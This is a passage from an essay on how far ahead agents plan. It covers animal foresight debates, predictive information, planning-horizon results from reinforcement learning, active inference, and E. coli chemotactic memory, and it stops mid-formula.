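In a commentary printed with the 2007 paper, Bischof-Köhler and Bischof explain why such a limit would matter. An animal with conflicting needs can only follow the strongest one and suppress the rest. People can arrange their needs along an imagined timeline and postpone some in favour of others. Bischof-Köhler and Bischof give the example of firewood, which is useful only to people who collect it before they are cold.

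Many animals store food when they are not hungry, so the hypothesis is false as a claim about all behaviour. Suddendorf and Corballis therefore restrict it to flexible behaviour that is not largely instinctive. To refute this version, an experimenter would first have to satisfy the animal's need, for example by letting it drink until it was no longer thirsty, and then give it a chance to secure a drink for a later situation that would make it thirsty again. The task should not resemble the species' instinctive behaviour, and the animal should not be able to learn the answer by association.

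An ape that saved a tool it could use to get a treat the next day would not refute the hypothesis, because it may want the treat already. Suddendorf and Corballis say that the hypothesis would become "increasingly untenable" if the same animal passed tests involving hunger, thirst and temperature, in different places and over different delays. A single clear case would logically refute a claim about all animals, but they ask for several because one success could have come from a specialised instinct or a lucky association.

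Bischof-Köhler and Bischof disagree with them about what causes the limit. They tested 170 children and found that five abilities emerge together at around the fourth birthday: understanding false beliefs, comparing the running times of hourglasses, delaying gratification, organising conflicting desires over time and anticipating future needs. These abilities were correlated even after allowing for age. Bischof-Köhler and Bischof conclude that all five depend on a single skill, noticing that one's present mood or viewpoint is only one among several. If they are right, animals lack one thing and partial foresight of future needs should be rare, whereas if foresight has many separate components, different species should have different parts of it. The correlations support a shared cause but do not identify it, since better language or attention might also improve all five scores.

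An agent that can imagine a future need may still not act on it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie points out in another commentary that the imagined future has to compete with present comfort. In one experiment he cites, volunteers often would not wait two minutes to quadruple their time on a video game. He suggests that people act for distant outcomes because imagining them produces emotion in the present. If so, being able to think about the future is necessary but not sufficient for having a future goal.

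### Updating a model and thinking about time

In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) divide minds by whether they can think about other times at all, not by whether they can relive or imagine particular events. They distinguish two systems for dealing with change. A *temporal updating system* keeps a model of how things are and changes it when new information arrives. A *temporal reasoning system* can also represent how things were or will be at other times. They argue that animals have only the updating system, that young children start with only that system, and that adults use both.

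A dog's model of the world contains the location of its food bowl even when the bowl is out of sight. If the owner moves the bowl from the kitchen to the porch and the dog finds it there, "bowl on porch" replaces "bowl in kitchen" in the model, and the dog goes to the porch from then on. It does not need a record that the bowl was once in the kitchen.

The dog can also turn up at the right time. Hoerl and McCormack accept that animals have internal clocks, meaning processes that change regularly as time passes. If food has usually arrived when the clock is in a certain state, that state can send the dog to the porch at six o'clock without the dog thinking about six o'clock. Similarly, if an animal has often met the same events in the same order, each event may prepare it for the next.

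A system like this can have a very long memory depth. "Bowl on porch" can guide the dog for years if nothing replaces it. The system's behaviour can also have effects months later. But it can go wrong when information arrives out of order. Suppose two postcards from a friend arrive in the same week. The first one you read says she is in Athens, and the second, delayed in the post, says she is in Rome. A system that only updates would now put her in Rome. To get the right answer, you have to use the dates to work out which city she visited later.

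An updating system stores "the bowl is on the porch", whereas a reasoning system can store "the bowl is on the porch at time t". A short horizon would mean that t never gets far from the present, but the dog's model has no t, so in the representational sense the dog has no horizon at all, not even a horizon of zero. Strictly speaking, it does not even represent its model as being about the present, because "now" only means something in contrast to other times.

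This disagreement with Levin goes deeper than the size of a dog's light cone. If Hoerl and McCormack are right, the time axis of his diagram can show how far back events affect an animal and how far ahead its behaviour has effects, but only humans could be placed on an axis showing how far into the past or future they can think.

Hoerl and McCormack also argue that each of the two systems has its own mechanism for delaying gratification, so patience alone doesn't show which system is at work. An animal that waits for a larger reward may have learned that waiting works, without comparing its situation now with its situation in five minutes. Adults keep the older system, and Hoerl and McCormack suggest that having both helps explain why everyday ideas about the nature of time appear to contradict themselves.

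### Caching, migration and hibernation

People who hold this view can accept everything biologists have found about animals that prepare for winter. A bird that migrates as the days get shorter may be responding only to day length, and a hibernating mammal that eats more in autumn may be responding to changes in its body. Both behaviours help the animal survive the coming winter, but neither requires the animal to have any representation of it.

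Some animals prepare the food they store in elaborate ways. Gray squirrels bite out the seeds of white oak acorns, though not red oak acorns, before burying them, which stops them from germinating. Moles bite worms in a way that keeps the worms alive but unable to escape. Suddendorf and Corballis ask whether such behaviour is fundamentally different from storing energy as body fat, and answer "Perhaps not." Body fat also serves a future need, but nobody thinks that it represents the winter.

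We can learn more from the failures of food-storing animals than from their successes. Suddendorf and Corballis describe an experiment in which rats kept hiding food in parts of a maze where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared, even though they avoided those places when looking for food. They had learned that the places were bad for finding food but did not use this when deciding where to store it. This is much easier to explain if hiding and searching were separate routines than if the rats stored food because they imagined collecting it. Young scrub jays also hide various objects well before they start retrieving them.

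But this evidence is only about particular behaviours. An animal could hoard by instinct and still plan in other parts of its life, just as most people blink without thinking about the dust they are keeping out but are able to think about it.

### Whether the standard is too high

Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff, who study children, are sympathetic to the Bischof-Köhler test but think it measures an unusually difficult kind of foresight. Adults often fail at it too, for example by buying more treats when they shop hungry. In their commentary, they also point out that people often pursue distant goals because of a present desire. At 7 a.m., for example, someone puts her medicine beside her drinking glass because she already wants to take it at 7 p.m. If present desires can support so much human planning, an animal that relies on them may still have goals for the future.

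A similar objection applies to the requirement to imagine a particular event. A woman who pays into a pension because she knows she will retire at 67 has a future goal, even if she never pictures her retirement. Under Suddendorf and Corballis's classification, her thinking could be semantic prospection, which falls short of mental time travel. Hoerl and McCormack's criterion fits this case better because it requires only that she can think about a later time.

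Planning depth, or how many steps ahead an agent can plan, is also separate from mental time travel. Atance and Meltzoff mention the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Five discs take at least 31 moves. A good player has to look many moves ahead but may not need to imagine herself at any later time. Planning tomorrow's breakfast takes far fewer steps but may draw much more on mental time travel. An animal could therefore do badly on tests of mental time travel and still be able to plan several steps ahead.

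Suddendorf and Corballis could reply that their strict conditions are a standard of evidence rather than a definition of having a future. They are strict because an event can change an animal's later behaviour without the animal retaining any information about the event. For instance, if an animal's memory of hiding food fades at a steady rate, the animal could avoid spoiled food by responding to how faint the memory is now, without thinking about the day it hid the food. In 2007 they saw no convincing evidence of mental time travel in other animals, but said that they could not firmly conclude that it was absent.

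### Whether behaviour can separate the accounts

The neuroscientist Moshe Bar thinks this caution puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. In his commentary he proposes that foresight is a continuum and that each species has as much of it as its way of life requires. He argues that a person could choose a friend's birthday present, which seems a clear case of planning, by combining associations between the friend's tastes, the prices of possible gifts and the buyer's budget. If human foresight is built from associations, finding associations behind an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal lacks foresight. Bar thinks crediting animals with a lesser degree of foresight is simpler than explaining each case by a different mixture of instinct and learning.

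He is right that an explanation can become too complicated to be credible. But it is hard to tell which explanation is simpler here, because "a smaller amount of foresight" is a short phrase for a mechanism that nobody has specified. Suddendorf and colleagues would still start with the leaner explanations, and they want independent replications.

Hummingbirds are a hard case for Hoerl and McCormack's dual-systems account. The birds learn how long flowers take to refill and time their visits to match. Suppose a bird drains a flower and finds it full again after the bird's internal clock has ticked 20 times. If the bird's model of the flower has only changed from "full" to "empty" and back to "full", it is unclear how the bird learns that refilling takes 20 ticks. Critics conclude that it must represent and remember the interval. A defender could answer that draining the flower restarts a clock,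 and that the bird learns to expect nectar when the clock reaches a certain state. Both explanations predict the same visits, so the disagreement is over whether the clock's state represents an amount of time, much as people might disagree over whether a thermostat's dial represents a temperature.

Information that arrives out of order should be a better test, but it is difficult to give to an animal. A dog that finds two scent trails from the same rabbit could follow the fresher one because it has worked out which came later, or because it has learned that stronger scents lead to rabbits. Any sign of age an animal can perceive is also a feature of the present, and the animal may be responding to that feature. Experimenters would need animals that could handle unfamiliar signs of order without training on each one.

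Viera and Margolis (2019), in *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time*, argue that animals represent some temporal relations, based on research on how animals perceive the order of events that reach different senses, such as a light and a sound. If an animal can tell that the light came first, it seems to represent at least one relation in time. This argument does not depend on animals being capable of mental time travel. Even if it succeeds, an animal that can order two events it has just perceived might still have no goals for tomorrow.

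Other commentators questioned the division into two systems. In *Problems with the dual-systems approach to temporal cognition*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2019) argue that a single system that becomes able to represent time better explains human development. Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani (2019) find the distinction useful, but question whether updating and reasoning use different representations and whether they are the only two processes. These objections could be correct even if no other animal can think about time, because a single system that gains this ability in childhood would still separate adult humans from animals that never gain it.

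*From temporal updating to temporal reasoning* (2019) adds support from research on young children. It reports evidence that they rely on updating, and proposes that they move on to reasoning as they learn to represent longer sequences of events and as their language and memory improve. This fits Hoerl and McCormack's claim that the change is gradual, but makes it harder to say when a child first has a future goal. In their reply, *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time* (2019), Hoerl and McCormack discuss several kinds of animal behaviour that commentators had cited against them.

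Suddendorf and Corballis eventually came to different views. Suddendorf, with Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, argued in the 2022 book *The Invention of Tomorrow* that the ability to envision the future while recalling the past was a key development in human evolution. According to a review of the book, Undark's *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), there is evidence that most members of the human lineage have had this ability since at least the time of *Homo erectus*. The reviewer says other animals cannot do this, "at least, not to the degree that we humans do it".

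Latham, Miller and Pedersen (2024) note in *Mental time travel in animals* that Corballis came to think mental time travel is much older than humans. In *Mental travels and the cognitive basis of language*, Corballis argues that behaviour and brain recordings show some form of it even in rodents, and that it may date far back in the evolution of animals that move. He thinks the ability to share such experiences through language evolved much more recently.

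## The view that horizons follow from information and the cost of planning

A driver on a clear motorway looks several hundred metres ahead, but in fog she watches the next few car lengths. The likely reason is that fog limits what she can usefully know about the road. Her place on a scale of minds and her ability to think about time can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. On this view, how far ahead an agent should look depends on how predictable its world is, how good its model of that world is, and how much time and effort planning takes. The same agent can therefore have different horizons in different situations.

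Even with perfect foresight, looking further ahead eventually stops improving a plan. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines a battery's effective planning horizon as the point beyond which more information about the future no longer raises profit. If a battery fills and empties within a few hours, for example, next month's electricity prices probably make no difference to what it should do tonight, so including them in the plan would only add computing time.

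### Which memories are worth keeping

An agent can predict the future only from what it has retained of the past. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define *predictive information* as the information that a system's past carries about its future. If an observer has watched for a time T and wants to know about the next T′, it is

I(T, T′) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′).

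S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, or roughly the average number of bits it takes to record one. If the future is independent of the past, as with tosses of a fair coin, recording both together takes as many bits as recording them separately, so the predictive information is zero.

Now suppose a light alternates between red and green, and you don't know which colour comes first. One bit is enough to record a stretch of any length, because the first colour determines the rest. The predictive information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and you get all of it from a single glance.

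If a coin has an unknown bias, earlier flips help you estimate it. If every bias is equally likely at the start, a thousand flips contain about 700 bits on average, but only four or five of those bits help predict future flips. You can keep all of that predictive information by recording only the number of heads and tails. Each time the number of flips doubles, you gain only about half a bit more information about future flips.

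Bialek and colleagues show that predictive information can follow three patterns as the observer watches for longer. It levels off when there is nothing more to learn, as with the light. It grows logarithmically when there is a fixed number of unknown quantities, such as the coin's bias. It grows faster, as a power of time, when there is always more structure to discover, which they think may be true of language. But if the world keeps producing new randomness, the total information grows in proportion to time, and *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* shows that the fraction of it that helps predict the future shrinks toward zero.

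Bialek and colleagues point out that acting takes time, so what an animal senses can guide it only if it carries information about the world at the moment the animal acts. They write that "nonpredictive information is useless to the organism". A bacterium with a four-second memory may lose very little by forgetting older concentrations, whether or not we call what it does prediction.

But predictive information is a total over the whole future, in which a bit about the next second counts as much as a bit about the next century, so it does not by itself give a horizon. It also does not measure how useful the information is. The phases of the moon are predictable for centuries, but predicting them does not help an animal whose food and predators are unaffected by the moon.

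### How quickly predictions fail

A simple model of growing errors gives an actual length of time. Suppose an agent measures the present state of its world with a small error δ, and that the error grows exponentially at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). If a is the largest error the agent can tolerate, its predictions remain useful until

δe^(λT) = a, so T = (1/λ) ln(a/δ).

If the tolerable error is 1,000 times the initial one, T is about 6.9/λ. For a system in which errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, which makes T about 20 days. (That is ten doublings, and ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.)

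Suppose the agent then gets instruments that are a thousand times better. The ratio a/δ rises to a million, but its logarithm rises only to 13.8, so T only doubles, from 20 days to 40. T would also double with the original instruments if errors grew half as fast.

The formula applies only when errors grow exponentially, and many do not. A clock that gains a second a day is wrong by a minute after 60 days. Its error grows linearly, so a clock that is a thousand times more accurate takes a thousand times as long, about 164 years, to be that wrong. An agent can also increase T by asking a less demanding question. Bialek and colleagues note that we might be able to predict the chance of rain in the coming week without being able to extrapolate the fluctuations in temperature.

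T also limits only predictions, so a system with feedback can pursue a goal well beyond the point where its predictions fail. A sailor can aim for a port six weeks away even if she can't forecast the wind beyond next week, because she can check her position every day and correct her course. She only needs to predict whether anything she can't undo will happen before her next correction.

### The cost of searching through plans

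An agent with a perfect model still has to find a good plan. With three options at each of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion, and each extra step triples that number.

A known subgoal makes the search much smaller. If the agent knows that a good route passes through a particular place after ten steps, it can plan the two halves separately. That leaves 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 sequences, nearly 30,000 times fewer than the full search. Much of this reduction comes from already knowing the subgoal. If the agent must try 100 candidate subgoals, it considers about 11.8 million sequences, still about 300 times fewer than the full search. But it will miss the best route if that route passes through none of the candidates.

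Abstraction also makes distant goals easier to plan for. Someone planning a trip from Leeds to Naples can treat "fly to Rome" as one step, although it involves thousands of movements. With three options at each of three steps, she compares 27 plans, whether each step lasts a minute or a month. If each step lasts a month, she can plan three months ahead with a planning depth of only three steps. But she has to trust each step to work as a unit, and "fly to Rome" is unreliable during an air traffic control strike.

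*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) does something similar with programs that predict where an agent will be after many steps rather than just the next one. A change in training made the predictions more accurate, especially beyond 200 steps. But the planner's success rate rose by only about 5 per cent in relative terms, because its plans mostly used jumps of 50 to 100 steps.

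The number of samples an agent needs to learn a task by trial and error can also grow exponentially with how far ahead it must look. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* shows that some algorithm can solve a task with at most T²Aᵂ samples, where T is here the length of the task in steps, A is the number of actions and W is the minimum number of steps a planner must look ahead. For a 100-step task with three actions, raising W from 3 to 10 raises this limit from 270,000 to about 590 million. In practice, many tasks are easier than W suggests. In 82 per cent of the tasks tested, a planner that used random play to estimate what lay beyond its search could look fewer than W steps ahead.

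### Planning with an inaccurate model

Looking further ahead could make an agent do worse even if planning took no time or energy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show that an agent that has learned its model from limited data should often plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge its success.

The reason is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for facts about the world. Suppose you have taken each of five buses once, and all were on time. In your model of the town, buses are now punctual, and the best plan under that model may be a journey with five tight connections. If you only plan as far as the next bus, you rely on fewer of these accidents at once.

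Jiang and colleagues put a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with a learned model. If H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon it uses to plan, and H_eval is the effective horizon by which we judge it, their result becomes

loss ≤ (H_eval − H)R + 2H²R √[ln(2SAN/ε)/(2n)].

R is the largest reward available in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. N is the number of policies (complete rules for choosing actions) that could be optimal given the known rewards and this planning horizon. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε.

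The term (H_eval − H)R is the possible loss from neglecting distant rewards. It shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, and is zero when H equals H_eval. The other term, the possible loss from errors in the model, grows with the square of H and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The sum is usually smallest at an intermediate value of H. If we ignore changes in N, the best H is proportional to the square root of n, so it doubles when the agent has four times as much data.

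The number of policies that could be optimal strengthens the case for a short horizon. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 cares only about the next reward, so if there are no ties, the only policy that can be optimal is to always take the largest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on how the world works. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of accidents in its data.

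This is a loose guarantee. In a world with ten states and two actions, an agent that used it to choose a horizon would plan ten steps ahead only after trying each action thousands of times in every state. The experiments therefore give a better idea of how large the effect is. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size and gave agents between 5 and 50 short runs of experience in each. They judged the agents with γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average stayed at or below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps.

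These worlds may exaggerate this very large gap. Each action led at random to one of five states, so an agent's choices soon had little effect on where it was. An agent would have more reason to look ahead in a world with long corridors or slow-growing crops.

They also tested a planner that had an accurate model but could not search all of it. The planner had to explore a map and collect valuable rocks, and it simulated a fixed number of possible futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Too little computation therefore reduced the best planning depth, as too little data did.

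An agent can choose a good horizon without knowing the true model. It can learn from one part of its data, test plans with different horizons on the rest, and keep the horizon that does best. At each amount of data in the experiments, this method did almost as well as the best fixed horizon. In *POMRL*, learners that relied more on correct prior knowledge did best with longer horizons, even with the same amount of data. Inherited knowledge could presumably lengthen an animal's best horizon in the same way.

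The best horizon can also vary from place to place, as it does for a driver who passes through patches of fog. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how fast its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans less far ahead where they accumulate faster. It learned more efficiently than agents that did not adjust their horizon this way.

Recent systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one learned model on four control tasks while changing only the planning horizon. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual six steps, and planning took more than three times as long.

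A model's accuracy at predicting the next step can be a poor guide to how well it supports long plans, though. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task, and the version that was worst at predicting the next step was by far the best at long plans. A more accurate model may have led the planner to commit to extreme actions. The versions also differed in how much of the recent past they used, which may have been the real cause. This finding is a reason not to measure accuracy by the next step alone, but it is weak evidence against the general result because it comes from three versions of one model on one task.

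How far ahead an agent needs to plan also depends on how much it can influence. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) show in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that an agent whose actions don't affect what happens next loses nothing by planning only for the next reward. For example, your choice of coat today doesn't change tomorrow's weather, so you can choose each day's coat separately, however good the forecast is. They also argue that short horizons may work better when an agent can't observe everything relevant, because situations it can't tell apart look equally promising. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari use the structure of a problem to derive an upper limit on how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by planning less far ahead.

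### Temporal depth in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats an agent as having a *generative model*, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce what the agent senses. The agent uses this model to infer what is happening and to choose a policy, which here means a sequence of actions. Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2018), in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, score policies by their *expected free energy*, which is lower for better policies:

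G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log probability of outcomes under the agent's preferences).

The formula gives a policy a higher score for reducing uncertainty as well as for producing outcomes the agent prefers. An animal in a dark room would first turn on the light, if it could. Once it had nothing more to learn, it would act only on its preferences.

A model has *temporal depth* if it represents sequences that unfold over time, and a deep model stacks these sequences in levels. Each state at one level sets the starting point for the level below, which runs through a whole sequence before the higher level moves on. Friston and colleagues compare this to a clock, whose second hand completes a circle for each tick of the minute hand. They apply the model to reading, where a reader works out a longer narrative from successive glances.

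Suppose each level takes ten steps for every step of the level above. With three levels, ten steps at the top cover 1,000 steps at the bottom, but no level has to handle a sequence longer than ten. Subgoals reduce the amount of planning in the same way. In these models, the preferences are usually at the top level, and the lower levels only reduce uncertainty about things relevant to the higher levels.

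Friston and colleagues' simulations aim to reproduce realistic eye movements and the brain's known electrical responses to surprising events. If they succeed, they show that a brain could work this way, but other hierarchical models might produce the same responses. The theory also doesn't specify how many levels any particular animal has, though it gives a reason to keep the number small. Free energy penalises complexity, so an extra level has to improve the model's accuracy enough to outweigh the added complexity.

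### Visual range and the value of planning

If horizons depend on information, animals that can see further should have more to gain from planning. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested this idea in simulations. They estimate that visual range increased about a hundredfold when vertebrates moved onto land. An animal under water may have about a second to react to a predator it has just seen, and an animal on land may have at least a hundred times longer.

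A simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator was 1.5 times as fast on average, and it chased the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random. Before each move, a planning prey simulated between 1 and 5,000 possible states. Even with 5,000 states, it could look only about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. The number of possible sequences multiplies with each move, and four directions over six moves already give 4,096.

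Mugan and MacIver compared the planner with a prey that used habits. The habit-based prey chose a complete route from those that had led to survival before, favouring the ones that had worked best, and followed it to the end regardless of what the predator did, so its planning depth was zero.

The first simulations took place in an empty grid, like open water, where the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Extra planning raised survival more when the prey could see further. Seeing further made a significant difference to prey that simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states, but not to those that simulated 100. Habit still did about as well as the most extensive planning at every visual range, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and mostly followed the edges of the grid.

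In the second set, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver generated 200 grids with ten levels of clutter. In nearly open and very cluttered grids, habit and planning again did not differ significantly. Planning was clearly better at medium levels of clutter, where patches of cover alternated with open ground. In these grids, the planners hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away, and the best route depended on where the predator went. When the prey in the most varied grids could see no more than five cells ahead, planners did only about as well as habit-following prey with unlimited vision.

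Planning at every step was also unnecessary. A prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas, and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones, survived about as often as one that planned all the time. (The difference was not statistically significant.)

Mugan and MacIver related the grids to real habitats by comparing the pattern of gaps between obstacles. Planning beat habit in grids that resembled land, with the greatest advantage in landscapes like savannas. Planning and habit did not differ significantly in grids that resembled sparse coastal waters or dense habitats such as coral reefs. Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving onto land may have helped planning to evolve.

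The simulations are good evidence that the value of planning depends on the habitat, but they probably favour planners. The prey had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, while real animals have to learn both. The simulations also favour habit, because the habitual routes came from the planner's earlier successes. An animal without a planner to copy might take a long time to find them.

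The evolutionary story is less certain. *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* reports that the eyes of the fish that gave rise to land animals tripled in size long before their fins became limbs, which fits the idea that seeing further came first. In *A short natural history of mental time travels*, Osvath and Johansson (2024) accept that life on land made planning more useful but doubt that the earliest land vertebrates planned. Amphibians still have the nerve cells that give fish their very fast escape response, and amphibian brains have changed relatively little.

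Osvath and Johansson give more weight to warm-bloodedness. Birds and mammals use about 20 times as much energy as similar cold-blooded animals, so they need much more food, and they can travel long distances in the cold and at night to find it. They also have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size. If this is right, planning was worthwhile only if an animal could see a distant opportunity, reach it, and eat enough to sustain the brain that planning requires.

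In a further check with live animals, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues had mice and a planning program evade a robot predator (*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, 2022). The program, which they based partly on this work on habitats, performed about as well as the mice and used orders of magnitude less computation than a common planning method.

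However, mice may perform similarly without planning in the same way. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with artificial agents that had learned to evade a predator by trial and error. When the predator was out of sight, the mice tended to wait and watch, while the agents headed straight for the goal. The mice also avoided the predator after a single blast of air, but the agents usually needed several. A mouse has more to lose from a real predator than an agent has from a low score, so different behaviour may be best for each.

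### What the view leaves open

The prey in open water survived equally often whether it simulated thousands of states or followed a habit. Information and the cost of planning explain why planning had no advantage there, but an observer can't use them to tell whether the prey, or a squirrel burying nuts, is planning or following a habit.

Hoerl and McCormack could therefore accept all the mathematics and still deny that animals think about time. They might even deny that the planner does, since it simulates one state after another but may have no concept of the past or the future. Levin could also accept the mathematics and use it to explain why some light cones are larger than others. The information view conflicts with theirs only if it claims that having a future goal is nothing more than behaving as though one had the right horizon.

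This view also leaves open why an agent cares about distant outcomes. In Jiang and colleagues' framework, the horizon for judging success is given as part of the problem, and the agent chooses only how far ahead to plan. Limited information and the effort of planning can explain why the person planting an acorn has a plan with so few steps, but not why she wants a tree to exist after her death.

The view could be made to explain any behaviour, because a researcher who can choose the tolerable error, the cost of planning and the agent's goals after seeing what an animal does can make almost any horizon look optimal. A better test would fix these in advance and change one condition at a time. An animal that adjusts to its circumstances should plan less far ahead when the location of food becomes less predictable, and further ahead when it has a more reliable map. Experimenters can try this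 with people and estimate their planning depth from their choices. If an animal's behaviour didn't change, it might be following a routine whose horizon suited its ancestors' environment but doesn't suit its own.

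## Whether microbes and cells anticipate the future

A squirrel's brain is too complicated for anyone to trace how it decides to bury a nut. Bacteria are easier to study because biologists have identified most of the molecules between a bacterium's sensors and its motors, and can disable them one at a time. Biologists know roughly what the cell remembers and how the memory changes its swimming, but they still disagree about whether a memory that improves later behaviour amounts to a goal about the future.

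### How a bacterium remembers the last few seconds

*E. coli* detects attractants with receptors that cluster at the ends of the cell and switch between on and off states. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* (Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues, 2010) describes how these receptors control swimming. When on, the receptors activate an enzyme that adds phosphate to a small protein called CheY. With phosphate attached, CheY binds to the cell's motors and makes the cell tumble. Attractant turns receptors off, so when more of it arrives, less CheY carries phosphate and the cell tends to keep swimming straight.

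That part of the pathway reacts in a fraction of a second. The memory is in methyl groups, chemical tags that other enzymes add to the receptors and later remove. Each tag pushes a receptor back towards "on". In Clausznitzer and colleagues' model, receptors gain tags while they are off and lose them while they are on. After a lasting rise in attractant, tags therefore build up until they cancel its effect, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again. Because this takes seconds, the number of tags reflects the concentration shortly before.

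When the cell swims into richer water, its receptors bind more attractant almost at once, but they still have the number of tags that suited the poorer water, so they turn off and the run continues. If the cell swims into poorer water, its receptors have too many tags for the attractant around them, so they turn on and the cell soon tumbles. The receptors' activity already depends on the difference between past and present attractant levels, so the cell does not need a separate step to calculate it.

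Segall and colleagues tested this with mutants that had defects in both tagging enzymes. The mutants still responded immediately, weighting the past second much as normal cells do, but they did not compare it with the seconds before. They also did not adapt within 12 seconds of a small step in concentration. So the tags seem to be the memory that the comparison depends on.

The record is imperfect and can mislead the cell. Clausznitzer and colleagues found that cells adapt much more slowly when attractant is added than when it is removed, and that their activity does not fully return to its earlier level after a large addition. *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011) points out that experiments do not support the common assumption that a tumble resets the memory. A cell that has just turned back towards water with less attractant still has a record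 of the rise it met while swimming the other way, which can briefly prolong a run in the wrong direction.

Each cell acquires this record during its own life, but evolution supplied the rule for using it, which is to run longer when attractant is rising. The pathway restores receptor activity to a set point, and nothing in it specifies a place to reach or an amount of food to find.

### How long the memory should last

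Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured the memory of single cells that they held still while changing the concentration of aspartate, an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*. In a typical cell, about 37 per cent of the response to a sudden change remained after 7.4 seconds. Segall and colleagues used a different method to get their figure of four seconds, so the two figures need not agree. Other experiments have found that adaptation lasts several minutes. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, suggest that the cells in those experiments may have belonged to different strains, or that very large stimuli may have overwhelmed the tagging enzymes.

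A longer memory does not always help a cell climb a chemical gradient. Andrews and colleagues simulated cells swimming in the same gradient for 80 seconds and varied how long the cells averaged the signal. Cells that averaged over about 0.3 seconds climbed roughly 250 micrometres. Those that averaged over 0.07 seconds climbed about 70 micrometres, because the random binding of molecules to receptors obscured the signal. Those that averaged over 25 seconds climbed about 90 micrometres, because they responded too late to real changes. The best averaging time depended on the gradient and the noise, so the 0.3-second figure does not apply generally.

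### What the cell can predict

The biophysicist Pieter Rein ten Wolde and his collaborators treat bacterial navigation as a prediction problem, because whether a bacterium should tumble depends on what it will meet if it keeps swimming.

*Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks* (Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde, 2015) simulated cells swimming at 20 micrometres a second through attractant whose concentration rose and fell every 400 micrometres. The cells had either the response measured in *E. coli* or a version three times as fast or half as fast. A cell's internal signal could carry information about the concentration it would meet later or about how much the concentration would change. How fast the cells climbed the gradient was closely related to the information about the change, but poorly related to the information about the later concentration. This makes sense because a signal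 that predicts only a high concentration ahead does not indicate whether the cell should turn round.

The signal affects when the next tumble comes, typically about a second later, so a prediction must reach at least a second ahead to be useful. In the simulations, predictions reached that far because information about the coming change took more than a second to fade.

Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, give a formula for shallow gradients. The correlation between how fast the concentration is changing now and how fast it will be changing t seconds later is

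e^(−t/τ), with τ ≈ 0.9 seconds.

The correlation is about 0.33 after one second, 0.11 after two and 0.004 after five. Mattingly and colleagues measured a τ of 1.19 seconds, which raises the one-second correlation to 0.43. In either case, the cell can predict almost nothing about five seconds from now because its own movement will have changed its course by then, probably through a tumble and otherwise through small random turns.

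The formula also helps explain why the cell responds to changes and adapts to steady levels. *E. coli* can detect changes against background concentrations that differ more than a hundredfold, but the concentration changes very little during one run. The current rate of change is therefore a fairly good guide to whether the concentration will rise or fall in the next second, while the current level is a poor one.

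The cell can predict only a second or two ahead, but its memory lasts seven to ten seconds. Although the current rate of change in principle contains all the useful information, the cell needs the longer memory because a comparison over a very short time produces a very small difference. In a gradient where the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 over a centimetre, it changes by only 0.2 per cent during a one-second run. If the tags kept up with the concentration perfectly, the receptors would not respond at all.

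Tjalma and ten Wolde (2024), in *Predicting concentration changes via discrete sampling*, separate two errors that the cell has to balance. A short memory leaves more random error from the cell's own chemistry, and a long one includes old changes that are little help in predicting the next one. The best memory is shorter in steeper gradients, where the signal is stronger, and in cells with more signalling proteins, which can take more samples. But the best length does not depend on how far ahead the cell needs to predict, as long as the current rate of change contains all the information about later rates. An observer could not then work out from the cell's memory how far ahead it was predicting.

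### The cost of predicting

The cell also has to pay for its predictions. Tjalma and colleagues write the cost as

C = λ(R + X) + cXΔμ/τᵣ.

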